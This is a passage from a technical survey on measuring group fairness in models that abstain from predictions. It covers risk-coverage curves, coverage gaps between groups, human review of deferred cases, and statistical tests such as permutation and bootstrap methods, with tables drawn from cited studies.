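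Real training methods can also fail to help the groups they are meant to help. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested models that estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. Some of the training methods penalised differences between patient groups, and others tried to improve results for the worst group. These methods typically did not improve performance or net benefit for any group compared with ordinary training followed by a suitable choice of threshold. Net benefit weighs correct treatment decisions against unnecessary treatment. The models did not abstain, so the study is only indirect evidence about risk-coverage curves.

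*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* proposes, as a criterion for future work, that no group's result worsen by more than a small tolerance. For risk-coverage curves, the evaluator would compare the area under each group's curve before and after a change to the model, and reject the change if any area rose by more than the tolerance.

### Precision gaps on four datasets

Bu and colleagues measure the gap as the area between the two groups' precision curves. They report this area for ordinary training, group DRO and their own sufficiency penalty, along with the area under the overall accuracy curve, where higher is better.

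| Dataset | Training method | Area under accuracy curve | Area between precision curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census data) | Ordinary | 0.931 | 0.220 |
| | Group DRO | 0.911 | 0.116 |
| | Sufficiency penalty | 0.887 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 0.852 | 0.094 |
| | Group DRO | 0.965 | 0.018 |
| | Sufficiency penalty | 0.975 | 0.013 |
| Civil Comments | Ordinary | 0.888 | 0.026 |
| | Group DRO | 0.944 | 0.013 |
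| | Sufficiency penalty | 0.943 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert-device | Ordinary | 0.929 | 0.064 |
| | Group DRO | 0.933 | 0.080 |
| | Sufficiency penalty | 0.934 | 0.031 |

The sufficiency penalty produced the smallest gap on all four datasets. The gap fell most on Adult, by 90%, but the researchers had altered that dataset to create a strong bias. On CelebA and Civil Comments, group DRO came within 0.005 and 0.003 of the sufficiency penalty, and these differences are too small to mean much without error margins.

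On CheXpert-device, group DRO slightly improved overall accuracy but widened the gap from 0.064 to 0.080, which an evaluator looking only at accuracy would have missed. Jones and colleagues had found that group DRO helped the worst group on this dataset, but they measured accuracy in groups defined by both diagnosis and device, while Bu and colleagues measured precision in groups defined by device alone. A method can therefore reduce one gap and widen another on the same kind of data.

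Levelling down seems most likely on the Adult dataset, because overall accuracy fell from 0.931 to 0.887 as the gap closed. However, accuracy could also have fallen because the model missed more high earners, even if precision did not fall in either group. We would need the area under each group's precision curve to tell, but the table has only the area between the curves.

The same limitation applies to CelebA and Civil Comments. Overall accuracy rose on both datasets, which makes a general decline unlikely but doesn't rule out lower precision in one group. The evidence for CheXpert-device is better because Bu and colleagues also plotted the group curves. They report that the sufficiency penalty improved precision for the worst group, so the gap did not close through levelling down alone.

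### Error gaps in regression

Shah and colleagues give enough detail to test for levelling down. For each model, they report the area under the overall curve, under each group's curve and between the two group curves. Risk is mean squared error, so lower is better in every column. The figures are averages over five runs.

Baseline 1 predicts an outcome and its variance with one network, and Baseline 2 uses a separate network for the variance. Algorithm 1 adds a fairness penalty to Baseline 1, and Algorithm 2 adds one to Baseline 2. The last column below is the absolute difference between the two groups' areas under the risk-coverage curves.

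| Dataset | Model | Overall area | Majority's area | Minority's area | Area between curves | Difference of areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Baseline 1 | 0.0371 | 0.0342 | 0.0442 | 0.0069 | 0.0100 |
| | Algorithm 1 | 0.0195 | 0.0207 | 0.0167 | 0.0052 | 0.0040 |
| | Baseline 2 | 0.0142 | 0.0129 | 0.0175 | 0.0079 | 0.0046 |
| | Algorithm 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0087 | 0.0120 | 0.0051 | 0.0033 |
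| Crime | Baseline 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0040 | 0.0345 | 0.0309 | 0.0305 |
| | Algorithm 1 | 0.0079 | 0.0045 | 0.0296 | 0.0298 | 0.0251 |
| | Baseline 2 | 0.0101 | 0.0060 | 0.0442 | 0.0272 | 0.0382 |
| | Algorithm 2 | 0.0117 | 0.0082 | 0.0375 | 0.0257 | 0.0293 |
| IHDP, treated | Baseline 1 | 0.3053 | 0.2000 | 0.3509 | 0.2266 | 0.1509 |
| | Algorithm 1 | 0.2435 | 0.2024 | 0.2849 | 0.2034 | 0.0825 |
| IHDP, untreated | Baseline 1 | 0.2041 | 0.2144 | 0.1983 | 0.0495 | 0.0161 |
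| | Algorithm 1 | 0.2017 | 0.2169 | 0.1877 | 0.0398 | 0.0292 |

The Insurance data concern annual medical expenses, and the IHDP data concern cognitive test scores of infants born prematurely. Males are the minority in both datasets. The Crime data cover 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict their rates of violent crime. The minority is the 532 communities where at least 20% of residents are Black.

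Each algorithm has a smaller area between curves than its baseline, and the minority's area also falls in all six comparisons, so levelling down alone doesn't explain any of these results. On Insurance, both groups improve. The majority's area rises by about 1% on both parts of IHDP, and on Crime it rises by about 12% for Algorithm 1 and 37% for Algorithm 2. With a tolerance of 5%, the safeguard described above would accept both algorithms on Insurance and IHDP and reject both on Crime.

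Part of the narrowing on Crime came from worse results for the majority. With Algorithm 1, the difference of areas fell by 0.0054, of which 0.0049 came from the minority's improvement and 0.0005 from the majority's decline. With Algorithm 2, it fell by 0.0089, of which 0.0022, about a quarter, came from the majority's decline.

An evaluator who chose among the four Crime models by the area between curves would pick Algorithm 2, which has the smallest at 0.0257, even though its area under each group's curve is larger than that of Baseline 1 or Algorithm 1. Compared with Baseline 1, the majority's area rises from 0.0040 to 0.0082 and the minority's from 0.0345 to 0.0375. The majority's increase is several times the variation between runs, while the minority's is within it. Algorithm 2 is thus clearly worse for the majority and shows no sign of being better for the minority.

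The overall area would not have revealed the original disparity either. For Baseline 1, the minority's area is 0.0345, almost nine times the majority's 0.0040, but the overall area is 0.0075, much closer to the majority's.

On the untreated part of IHDP, Algorithm 1 increased the difference of areas from 0.0161 to 0.0292 but reduced the area between curves from 0.0495 to 0.0398. If all the figures use the same axis and range, the formula for *N* explains why the two measures moved in opposite directions. The minority has the smaller total area in both models, but the curves cross. Algorithm 1 reduced the area where the minority does worse from 0.0167 to 0.0053 and left the area where the majority does worse almost unchanged (0.0328 before, 0.0345 after). Whether this made the model fairer depends on whether an advantage for the minority at some coverages should offset a disadvantage at others.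 The test set has only about 120 infants, so the change may be partly noise.

### A consistency check on published areas

A reader can check some published gaps without the underlying data. On one axis and over one range, the area between curves can never be smaller than the absolute difference of the areas:

$$\left|\int_a^b \big(R_B(c)-R_A(c)\big)\,dc\right| \le \int_a^b \big|R_B(c)-R_A(c)\big|\,dc$$

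Positive and negative gaps can cancel on the left side but not on the right. The rule still holds after averaging over several runs, because averaging can only add cancellation on the left.

Three of the twelve rows from Shah and colleagues break this rule:

| Row | Difference of areas | Area between curves |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, Baseline 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0069 |
| Crime, Baseline 2 | 0.0382 | 0.0272 |
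| Crime, Algorithm 2 | 0.0293 | 0.0257 |

Rounding to four decimal places could cause a discrepancy of less than 0.0002, but the smallest discrepancy here is 0.0031. The three figures in each of these rows therefore can't all be correct areas on the same axis and range.

One possible explanation is that the group areas and the area between curves use different axes. In the worked example, the group averages on pooled coverage are 4.1% and 24.9%, a difference of 20.9 points, while the average absolute gap on each group's own coverage is 19.5 points. A table that combined those group averages with that gap would break the rule, even though every number in it was correct.

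Different coverage ranges or a copying mistake could have the same effect. The published version by Shah and colleagues contains the same twelve rows and does not specify the axis or range for the areas. Its graphs label coverage from 0.2 to 1.0, but the integration may have started at a different value, so the cause remains unknown.

The failed check weakens the claim that Algorithm 2 has the smallest gap on Crime. If Algorithm 2's group areas are right and share an axis, its area between curves must be at least 0.0293, so the true figure could be above or below Algorithm 1's 0.0298. By the difference of areas, Algorithm 1 has the smallest gap, at 0.0251. Algorithm 2's difference of 0.0293 is below Baseline 1's 0.0305, although Algorithm 2 has larger areas for both groups. The example of a narrower gap with worse results for both groups therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful figure, though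 the margin is small.

A row can pass the check and still be wrong. An earlier draft by Shah and colleagues lists the overall area and the area between curves for Baseline 1 on the treated IHDP data in the opposite order, as 0.2266 and 0.3053. Both numbers are larger than the 0.1509 difference between the group areas, so both versions pass.

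## Measuring which group the model abstains on more

Selective risk counts only the people who receive a prediction, so a group's error rate can look low because the model has abstained on most of the group. In the bird tests by Sahoo and colleagues, SigLIP's worst-group error with species names roughly halved as the target coverage fell from 90% to 70%. At the 70% target, the model answered 71% of all photographs but only 49% of those in its least-answered group. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for uncertainty estimates in fairness research, points out that a model allowed to abstain on almost everything can easily get an optimal score.

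### The coverage gap

The coverage gap at a threshold is the pooled coverage minus the coverage of the least-answered group:

$$\Delta(\tau) = C(\tau) - \min_g C_g(\tau)$$

At 60% pooled coverage in the worked example, the model answers 65% of inputs from group A and 40% from group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. The evaluator can repeat the subtraction at every threshold and plot the gap against pooled coverage.

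| Pooled coverage | A's coverage | B's coverage | Coverage gap | B's share of abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.5% | 10.0% | 10.0 points | 22.5% |
| 40% | 44.4% | 22.5% | 17.5 points | 25.8% |
| 60% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points | 30.0% |
| 80% | 83.8% | 65.0% | 15.0 points | 35.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points | – |

The coverage gap curve always starts and ends at zero, because the model answers nobody at one end and everybody at the other. A coverage gap therefore means little without the pooled coverage at which it occurs. A smaller gap can also occur with a larger ratio between the groups' abstention rates. The gap is smaller at 80% pooled coverage than at 60%, but at 80% the model abstains on 35% of B and 16% of A, so it abstains on B more than twice as often.

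The gap also depends on the group's size, because pooled coverage includes the group itself. With two groups, the gap is the difference between their coverages multiplied by the population share of the group the model answers more often, or 25 × 0.8 = 20 points here. If A and B were the same size, coverages of 65% and 40% would give a gap of only 12.5 points. Evaluators who compare datasets with different group proportions should therefore report each group's coverage as well as the gap.

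### When coverage is equal at every threshold

Sahoo and colleagues prove that the coverage gap is zero at every threshold if and only if the confidence score is independent of group, a condition that also serves as a general fairness criterion. Independence means that the scores have the same distribution in every group. The proof has two steps:

1. Pooled coverage is a weighted average of the group coverages. An average equals its smallest member only if all the members are equal, so a gap of zero means that every group has the same coverage.
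2. If this is true at every threshold, the same share of each group lies above every possible score. The groups' score distributions are then identical.

An operator who uses a single threshold needs equal coverage only at that threshold, which can happen even if the distributions differ. Equal coverage also does not imply equal accuracy. The model with crossing curves in the previous section answers the same share of inputs from each group at every threshold, yet the groups' error rates differ by up to 5 points.

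Independence is hard to combine with calibration when the groups have different error rates. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the model's accuracy on that group. The model is right for 90% of A and 80% of B, so calibrated scores would average 0.9 in A and 0.8 in B. Their distributions would therefore differ, and so would coverage at some thresholds.

### The area of a coverage deficit

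A group's coverage deficit is the pooled coverage minus the group's own coverage. Sahoo and colleagues show that its area over all thresholds depends on only two numbers. One is the group's share of the population, π_g. The other, written *u*_g here, is the probability that a random member of the group has higher confidence than a random person outside it, with ties counting as half. Then

$$\int_0^1 \big(c - C_g(c)\big)\,dc = (1-\pi_g)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - u_g\right)$$

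The argument resembles the one for AUGRC. If we draw a person from the whole population, set the threshold at that person's score, and then draw a member of group *g*, the chance that the model answers this member is the group's average coverage. This chance is ½ if the first person also belongs to *g* and *u*_g otherwise. The group's average coverage is therefore ½π_g + (1 − π_g)*u*_g, and subtracting this from the average pooled coverage of ½ gives the formula.

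In the worked example, a person in B can be paired with a person in A in 160,000 ways. The person in B is in the more confident band in 39,825 pairs, and both are in the same band in 30,350. Counting each tie as half a pair gives a total of 55,000, so *u*_B is 0.344 and the formula gives 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.344) = 0.125. Joining the gaps in the table with straight lines, starting from zero at 0% coverage, gives the same area. Across all levels of pooled coverage, the model answers an average of 37.5% of B and 50% of the whole population.

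This area does not determine the gap at any one threshold. It can be zero even for a group that the model answers less often at some thresholds and more often at others. With several groups, the group the model answers least often may change along the curve, so the area under the coverage gap is at least as large as the largest deficit area of any single group.

### An audit of two confidence scores

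Sahoo and colleagues used the coverage gap to compare two confidence scores for the three image-and-text models described earlier. One was the difference between the model's raw scores for its top two categories. The other was maximum logit, the raw score of the top category. Switching between them changes which images the model answers but not its predictions.

The groups are the four combinations of bird and background on Waterbirds and the six contexts on NICO++. The NICO++ test set has 17,775 images of 60 kinds of object. The researchers chose one threshold for all groups, aiming for 80% coverage, and the models answered between 79% and 82% of the test images. Each cell below shows the result with the top-two difference first, then with maximum logit. The Waterbirds results use species names.

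| Dataset | Model | Coverage gap (points) | Pooled risk | Worst group's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | OpenAI CLIP | 13.3 → 4.2 | 9.8% → 12.2% | 28.1% → 26.1% |
| | LAION CLIP | 22.0 → 4.0 | 7.3% → 9.2% | 25.7% → 25.4% |
| | SigLIP | 15.6 → 6.2 | 1.5% → 3.0% | 5.3% → 7.1% |
| NICO++ | OpenAI CLIP | 6.1 → 6.4 | 6.6% → 10.9% | 11.3% → 16.7% |
| | LAION CLIP | 7.3 → 4.7 | 5.2% → 9.3% | 8.8% → 15.4% |
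| | SigLIP | 9.6 → 5.3 | 1.9% → 5.8% | 2.6% → 9.1% |

On Waterbirds, switching to maximum logit made coverage much more even across groups. LAION CLIP answered about 76% of the examples in its least-answered group, up from 60%. Pooled risk rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points, and the changes in the worst group's risk were within sampling error. On NICO++, the same switch raised the worst context's risk by 5.4 to 6.6 points. It also did much less to reduce the coverage gap, which grew slightly for OpenAI CLIP.

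The scores behave differently because maximum logit equals the average of the top two raw scores plus half their difference. The average reflects how well the image matches the descriptions, and the difference reflects how clearly one category outscores the other. On Waterbirds, the difference carried most of the information about the background. It was higher for a bird on its usual background than for a bird on an unusual one with probability 0.69 to 0.75, compared with 0.58 to 0.61 for maximum logit. Among correct predictions, the probability for the difference was still 0.67 to 0.72, so the lower confidence for birds on unusual backgrounds does not come only from extra errors. On NICO++, the average carried slightly more group information than the difference, although the contrast was clear for only one model.

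A more accurate model can have a larger coverage gap. On Waterbirds, accuracy was 84.5% for the smaller version of OpenAI CLIP and 95.0% for the bigger one, but the coverage gap using the top-two difference rose from 13.3 to 31.8 points. Using maximum logit instead reduced the bigger version's gap by 18.8 points but raised the worst group's risk by 7.4 points. For LAION CLIP, the bigger version had a smaller gap than the smaller version, 9.1 points compared with 22.0.

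### Comparing a score with added noise

Making abstention more random also narrows a coverage gap. If the model abstained entirely at random, every group would have the same coverage on average, but abstaining would no longer lower the expected error rate on the inputs the model answers. A new confidence score is therefore useful only if it achieves a better combination of coverage gap and error rate than making abstention more random does.

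Suppose an operator in the worked example wants 60% coverage, applies the usual threshold to a random half of the people and answers 60% of the other half at random. On average, the model would answer 62.5% of A and 50% of B, which halves the coverage gap to 10 points. Pooled risk would rise from 6.2% to 9.1%. A new score with a gap of 10 points would have to keep pooled risk below 9.1% to do better than this. (B's own risk would fall from 25% to 22%, because the model's confidence ranks B worse than chance, while A's would rise from 3.3% to 6.5%.)

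Sahoo and colleagues mixed the percentile rank of the top-two difference with a random number, using 11 weights and 20 random draws for each. They call a score "noise-dominated" if one of these mixtures does at least as well on both coverage gap and pooled risk and better on at least one. On Waterbirds with species names, maximum logit was not noise-dominated for any of the three models, and its pooled risk was 2.1 to 3.3 points lower than the mixtures would give at the same gap. On NICO++, it was noise-dominated for OpenAI CLIP and within 0.4 points of the mixtures for the other two models, so abstaining partly at random would have achieved most of the same benefit.

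### Coverage gaps between groups of people

The groups in this audit are image backgrounds and contexts, not people, so Sahoo and colleagues call for measuring group coverage directly wherever a model is used on people.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) compares abstention rates across groups of school students, using three models that predict the students' answers to maths questions. At 80% coverage, the models abstained on 19–22% of cases for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. By age, the rates were 15–18% in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in years 9 to 11. The paper does not treat the age difference as unfair, because older students probably face harder questions. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing age groups on equally difficult questions.

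A lack of data may also cause a gap. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* argues that a model with a confidence threshold abstains most on small subgroups because it has less evidence about them. It sorts people in the Adult census data into subgroups with identical recorded characteristics. Of the non-white people, 37% were in subgroups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people.

A group may also contain more cases of a rare outcome. Pugnana and Ruggieri report that standard methods tend to abstain more often on the rarer outcome. In the earlier disease example, 35% of B and 10% of A have the disease, so a model that abstains more on people who have it would tend to abstain more on B.

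### What abstention costs the person

The effect of an abstention depends on what happens next. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines lending and criminal sentencing under UK law. A loan applicant whose case goes to manual review waits longer and depends on the judgement of an individual loan officer. Two applicants with similar finances can go through different procedures because the model has less data on people like one of them. In sentencing, judges normally decide unaided, so whether an abstention helps or harms the defendant depends on how well the judge decides.

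Sargeant and colleagues argue that an abstention threshold could amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. The Act prohibits a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An organisation would have to show that less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the model, would not be enough.

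Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution may also abstain deliberately, using uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions on people it would rather not serve.

Abstention benefits a group when the reviewer makes fewer mistakes on the cases the model abstains on than the model would have made. At 80% pooled coverage in the worked example, the model abstains on 130 people in A and 70 in B. It would have been wrong about 43 of those in A (33%) and 10 of those in B (14%). If a reviewer is wrong in 20% of the cases in each group, abstention helps A, where total errors fall from 80 to 63, but harms B, where they rise from 40 to 44.

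### What human reviewers do with the open cases

Simulations often assume that people decide the cases a model abstains on as they would if no model were involved. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen set of clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and showed a message saying that the model deferred to them. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

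| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without AI. The paper suggests that some clinicians took an abstention to mean that the patient did not have the condition. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, although this comparison was exploratory. The study did not compare groups of patients, but if the effect is similar in every group, a group with more abstentions will have more missed treatments.

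The mix of open cases can also affect how accurate reviewers are. In a user study, *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that people were less accurate on whichever category made up most of their cases. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one. Moving the threshold changes the mix, so it can also change a reviewer's error rate.

Reviewers can also add their own bias. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that when lenders overruled a credit model, most of the overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged.

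### Methods that equalise abstention or error

Equalising coverage directly requires a separate threshold for each group, so each person's group must be known. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) uses such thresholds to fix each group's coverage in advance, and assumes that someone then handles the unanswered cases accurately and fairly.

If the model in the worked example answered 65% of each group, pooled risk would be 7.2%, compared with 6.8% for a single threshold at the same pooled coverage. About 37 more people in B would receive a prediction, and seven or eight of those predictions would be wrong. B's selective risk would be 23.1%, so equal coverage does little to reduce the error rate in B.

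*Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method that together limits the abstention rate in each group, the difference in outcomes between groups, and any increase in a group's error rate. An optimisation program finds the best decisions for the training data, and a second model learns to imitate them on new cases. Requiring similar abstention rates across groups increases overall error. The limits on error hold exactly only for the training data, and accuracy fell slightly in some tests.

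The method also reverses some predictions, because abstention alone may not bring the groups' acceptance rates close enough. In one of the paper's examples, a model accepts 30% of one group and 70% of another, and the operator wants the rates to be within 10 points of each other. If the model may abstain on at most 10% of each group, abstention can lower the higher rate only to 60%. The method lowers it to 40% by rejecting another 20% of that group, all of whom the original model would have accepted.

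*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) describes a classifier that abstains on predictions that look unfair as well as on uncertain ones. When predicting income, the system checks for patterns of unfavourable predictions for particular groups, then compares the person with similar white men. If a prediction looks unfair, the system abstains when its confidence is high and reverses the prediction when its confidence is low. A reviewer sees the reasons for each fairness-based abstention.

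At a target coverage of 80%, ordinary confidence-based abstention raised a random forest's accuracy from 78% to 83%. However, the share of high earners wrongly predicted to have a low income differed by 40 percentage points between white men and Black women. The new system reduced the largest difference between groups to 20 points and was 80% accurate.

Some methods do not need to know a person's group when the model is in use. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes one for dividing medical images between a model and clinicians. The classifier in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* assesses small subgroups with the help of the larger groups they belong to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every available prediction. For example, if 50 of 100 people with identical records have the outcome, either prediction would be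 wrong for half of them.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show every prediction and attach a warning to the uncertain ones. Coverage is then 100% in every group, but the warnings fall on the same people as the abstentions would have. A lender who treats a warning as a reason to refuse a loan could leave those people worse off than the prediction alone would. Evaluators of such a system should therefore plot the share of each group that receives a warning, in place of coverage.

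## Allowing for small groups and sampling error

The curves in the worked example come from 1,000 people, and another 1,000 from the same population would give somewhat different ones. The uncertainty is greatest at the left end of group B's curve, where the model answers only 20 people and makes 6 errors. A 95% Wilson interval shows which true error rates are reasonably compatible with such a count. With an error rate of *p* among *n* answered cases and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are

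$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Sahoo and colleagues report Wilson intervals for each group's risk. For 6 errors in 20 answers, the interval runs from 14.5% to 51.9%. The simpler textbook interval has zero width when a group has no errors, which often happens at low coverage. The Wilson interval for 25 answers without an error extends up to 13%.

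| Pooled coverage | A's risk | B's risk | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1% (0.3–4.0) | 30.0% (14.5–51.9) | 28.9 (13.2–50.8) |
| 40% | 2.0% (1.0–4.0) | 26.7% (16.0–41.0) | 24.7 (13.8–39.1) |
| 60% | 3.3% (2.1–5.2) | 25.0% (16.8–35.5) | 21.7 (13.3–32.3) |
| 80% | 5.5% (4.0–7.5) | 23.1% (16.7–31.0) | 17.6 (10.8–25.6) |
| 100% | 10.0% (8.1–12.3) | 20.0% (15.0–26.1) | 10.0 (4.5–16.4) |

The intervals for the gap combine the two groups' Wilson intervals. The lower end, for example, is the gap minus the square root of (B's risk − B's lower end)² + (A's upper end − A's risk)².

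B's error rate is clearly higher than A's at every coverage. It is less certain that the gap grows at low coverage, because the lower end of the gap's interval stays between 13 and 14 points from 60% coverage down to 20%.

It is also uncertain whether abstention raises B's error rate in the wider population. Every interval for B includes 20%, its error rate at full coverage. B's ranking quality is 0.41, but if confidence were unrelated to correctness in B, about one sample in twelve would have a ranking quality at least that far from 0.5 by chance.

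### How group size affects AURC

A single confident error raises AURC more in a small group than in a large one. An error on the most confident prediction adds 0.052 in a group of 100 but only 0.0075 in a group of 1,000.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being wrong on every prediction in both groups, whatever its confidence. The true AURC is then 0.10 in each. The standard deviation of the measured AURC is about

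$$\sqrt{\frac{2e(1-e)}{n}}$$

where *e* is the error rate. This is 0.042 for the group of 100 and 0.013 for the group of 1,000. Values of 0.06 or 0.14 would be unremarkable in the smaller group, even though the model serves both groups equally well. The measured AURC is also about 1.4 times as variable as the ordinary error rate here.

AURC has a small bias as well. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* gives a formula for the average error in the weight of a case, which simplifies to

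$$\text{bias}(G) = \frac{1}{n}-\sum_{k=n}^{\infty}\frac{G^k}{k}$$

where *G* is the share of the population whose confidence is no higher. Low-confidence cases get slightly too much weight and the most confident ones too little. In a group of 100, a case at the edge of the most confident hundredth gets an average weight of 4.4 instead of 4.6.

The bias pulls AURC towards the ordinary error rate, so a small group tends to look slightly worse than it should if the model ranks its errors well, and slightly better if it ranks them badly. The effect is usually small. If 10% of predictions are wrong and all the errors are in the less confident half, AURC in a group of 100 is on average only 0.001 too high.

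The paper also proves that the estimate approaches the population value at a rate of √(ln *n*/*n*). This quantity is 1.8 times as large for 200 cases as for 800. In tests on batches of 8 to 1,024 cases, the average error of the estimate fell as the batches grew.

When groups differ in size, an evaluator can draw many random subsets of the larger group, each as big as the smaller group, and compute AURC for each. This removes the effect of the size difference from the comparison, and the spread of the AURC values shows how much AURC can vary between samples of that size.

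### Label mistakes among confident errors

Jones et al. and Traub et al. both found that some of a model's most confident errors may be mistakes in the test labels. A sampling interval does not account for these mistakes, because resampling the data keeps the wrong labels.

In the worked example, A's risk of 1.1% at 20% coverage comes from 2 errors in 180 answers. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about 2 of those 180 answers would have a wrong label, which could account for both errors. The earlier finding that B's error rate is 27 times A's at this coverage therefore depends on A's two errors. If two of B's six errors in band 1 were label mistakes, its risk there would fall from 30% to 20% and its AURC from 0.244 to 0.211.

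Evaluators should have reviewers check the most confident errors in every group by hand. Checking errors alone can only lower the measured error rate, so reviewers should also check some confident predictions that match their labels. They should not know a case's group or the model's prediction.

### Why equal groups show a gap

The absolute area between two groups' curves counts every gap as positive, so random differences can't cancel out, and the area is above zero even when the groups don't really differ. In band 1 of the worked example, the model makes 8 errors on 200 people, 20 of whom are in group B. If those errors fell on the 200 people at random, the two groups' error rates would differ by 3.8 percentage points on average. A difference as large as the observed 28.9 points would occur less than once in 80,000 random assignments.

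Researchers in education have studied the same problem in ABROCA, the absolute area between two groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of positive cases a model detects against its false alarm rate. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups with identical true curves and an AUC of 0.8. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. An ABROCA of 0.08 could therefore be strong evidence of a disparity in a large test set but no evidence of one in a small test set.

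### Shuffling group labels

Borchers (2025), in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, found that none of the standard distributions tested fits ABROCA, and proposed a permutation test instead. The same test works for the area between risk-coverage curves:

1. Compute the area between the groups' curves.
2. Shuffle the group labels, leaving every prediction and confidence score unchanged.
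3. Recompute the area, and repeat many times. The results form the null distribution, which shows how large the area would be if group labels didn't matter.
4. Add one to the number of shuffled areas at least as large as the real one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. This is the *p*-value.

If a person contributes several cases, those cases should be resampled together. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this in an audit of models that predict students' answers, where some groups had well over 100 predictions per student.

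The evaluator can shuffle everyone together or only within subsets called strata. This choice determines which explanations for a gap the test rules out.

| Shuffle labels within | What stays fixed in each group | What a small *p*-value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The whole test set | Size | The groups differ in confidence, correctness or both |
| Each true outcome | How common the outcome is | The groups differ beyond the frequency of the outcome |
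| Correct predictions and errors, separately | Full-coverage error | Abstention affects the groups differently, beyond their initial error rates |
| Each confidence band | Coverage | The groups' error rates differ at the same confidence |

Shuffling correct predictions and errors separately reproduces the group-agnostic reference of Jones and colleagues, which they also define by random sampling. In the worked example, B's risk at 80% coverage would average 14.4% over such shuffles and fall between 11.5% and 17.3% in about 95% of them, but B's actual risk is 23.1%. The data are therefore strong evidence that abstention works worse for B than for A, though they don't establish that abstention raises B's error rate.

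Shuffling across the whole test set can understate the noise. It would put about 40 members of B in band 1 instead of the actual 20, and the average gap due to chance there would be about 3 points instead of 3.8. Shuffling within confidence bands avoids this because it preserves each group's coverage.

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that a plain shuffle tests whether two groups have identical distributions, not whether they have the same value of a particular metric. Suppose two groups have equal mean error in a regression task, but the smaller group has 200 people and twice the standard deviation of the larger one, which has 800. By their formulas, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 18% of the time. They correct this by dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, recalculated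 for every shuffle. When an outcome is more common in one group, they also recommend shuffling only among people with the same true outcome.

A large *p*-value does not show that the groups are equal. In simulations by Borchers, 1,000 test cases split evenly between two groups gave an 80% chance of detecting a disparity only when the groups' AUCs differed by at least 0.1. With a 90:10 split between groups or outcomes, the chance remained low even with 2,000 cases.

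### Resampling within groups

A *p*-value doesn't show how large a gap might be. For that, evaluators use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test data with replacement and measures how much the results vary:

1. Resample within each group, keeping its size fixed. If several cases come from one person, resample people instead of cases.
2. Recompute each group's curve, area and coverage.
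3. To compare two models or confidence scores, evaluate both on the same resample and record the difference.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Using the same resample for both models removes the variation they share, such as that caused by an unusually difficult set of cases. Sahoo and colleagues compared confidence scores this way. In their background test, they also resampled original birds instead of edited images, because four images of the same bird are not independent.

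The evaluator should state whether the thresholds are recalculated for each resample. Sahoo and colleagues kept theirs fixed, so their intervals describe a system whose thresholds are already set. When they also resampled the data used to set the thresholds, the intervals became about a tenth wider. Neither set of intervals includes the effect of retraining the model. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates fairness corrections for early warning systems, makes the same distinction. Its intervals come from 5,000 resamples with all learned parameters fixed, and its smallest group has only 42 test cases.

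The bootstrap works poorly for absolute gaps near zero, because resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the data. Dang and colleagues found an ABROCA of 0.004 for students from deprived areas under one model, with a bootstrap interval of 0.005 to 0.016. The interval excluded both zero and the estimate, yet the permutation test gave a *p*-value of 0.871. They therefore relied on permutation tests for single ABROCA values and used the bootstrap for differences between models, which can be positive or negative.

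A minimum number of answered cases has to apply to the resamples too. When Sahoo and colleagues compute the interval for the worst group's risk, they exclude any resample in which a group has fewer than 25 answered cases. Estimates for groups that reach this minimum can still be imprecise, since 5 errors in 25 answers give an interval of 9% to 39%. The report should still include groups below the minimum, giving their coverage and noting that their risk is unknown. Otherwise, a model could abstain on most of a group and the report wouldn't show it.

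### Auditing many groups

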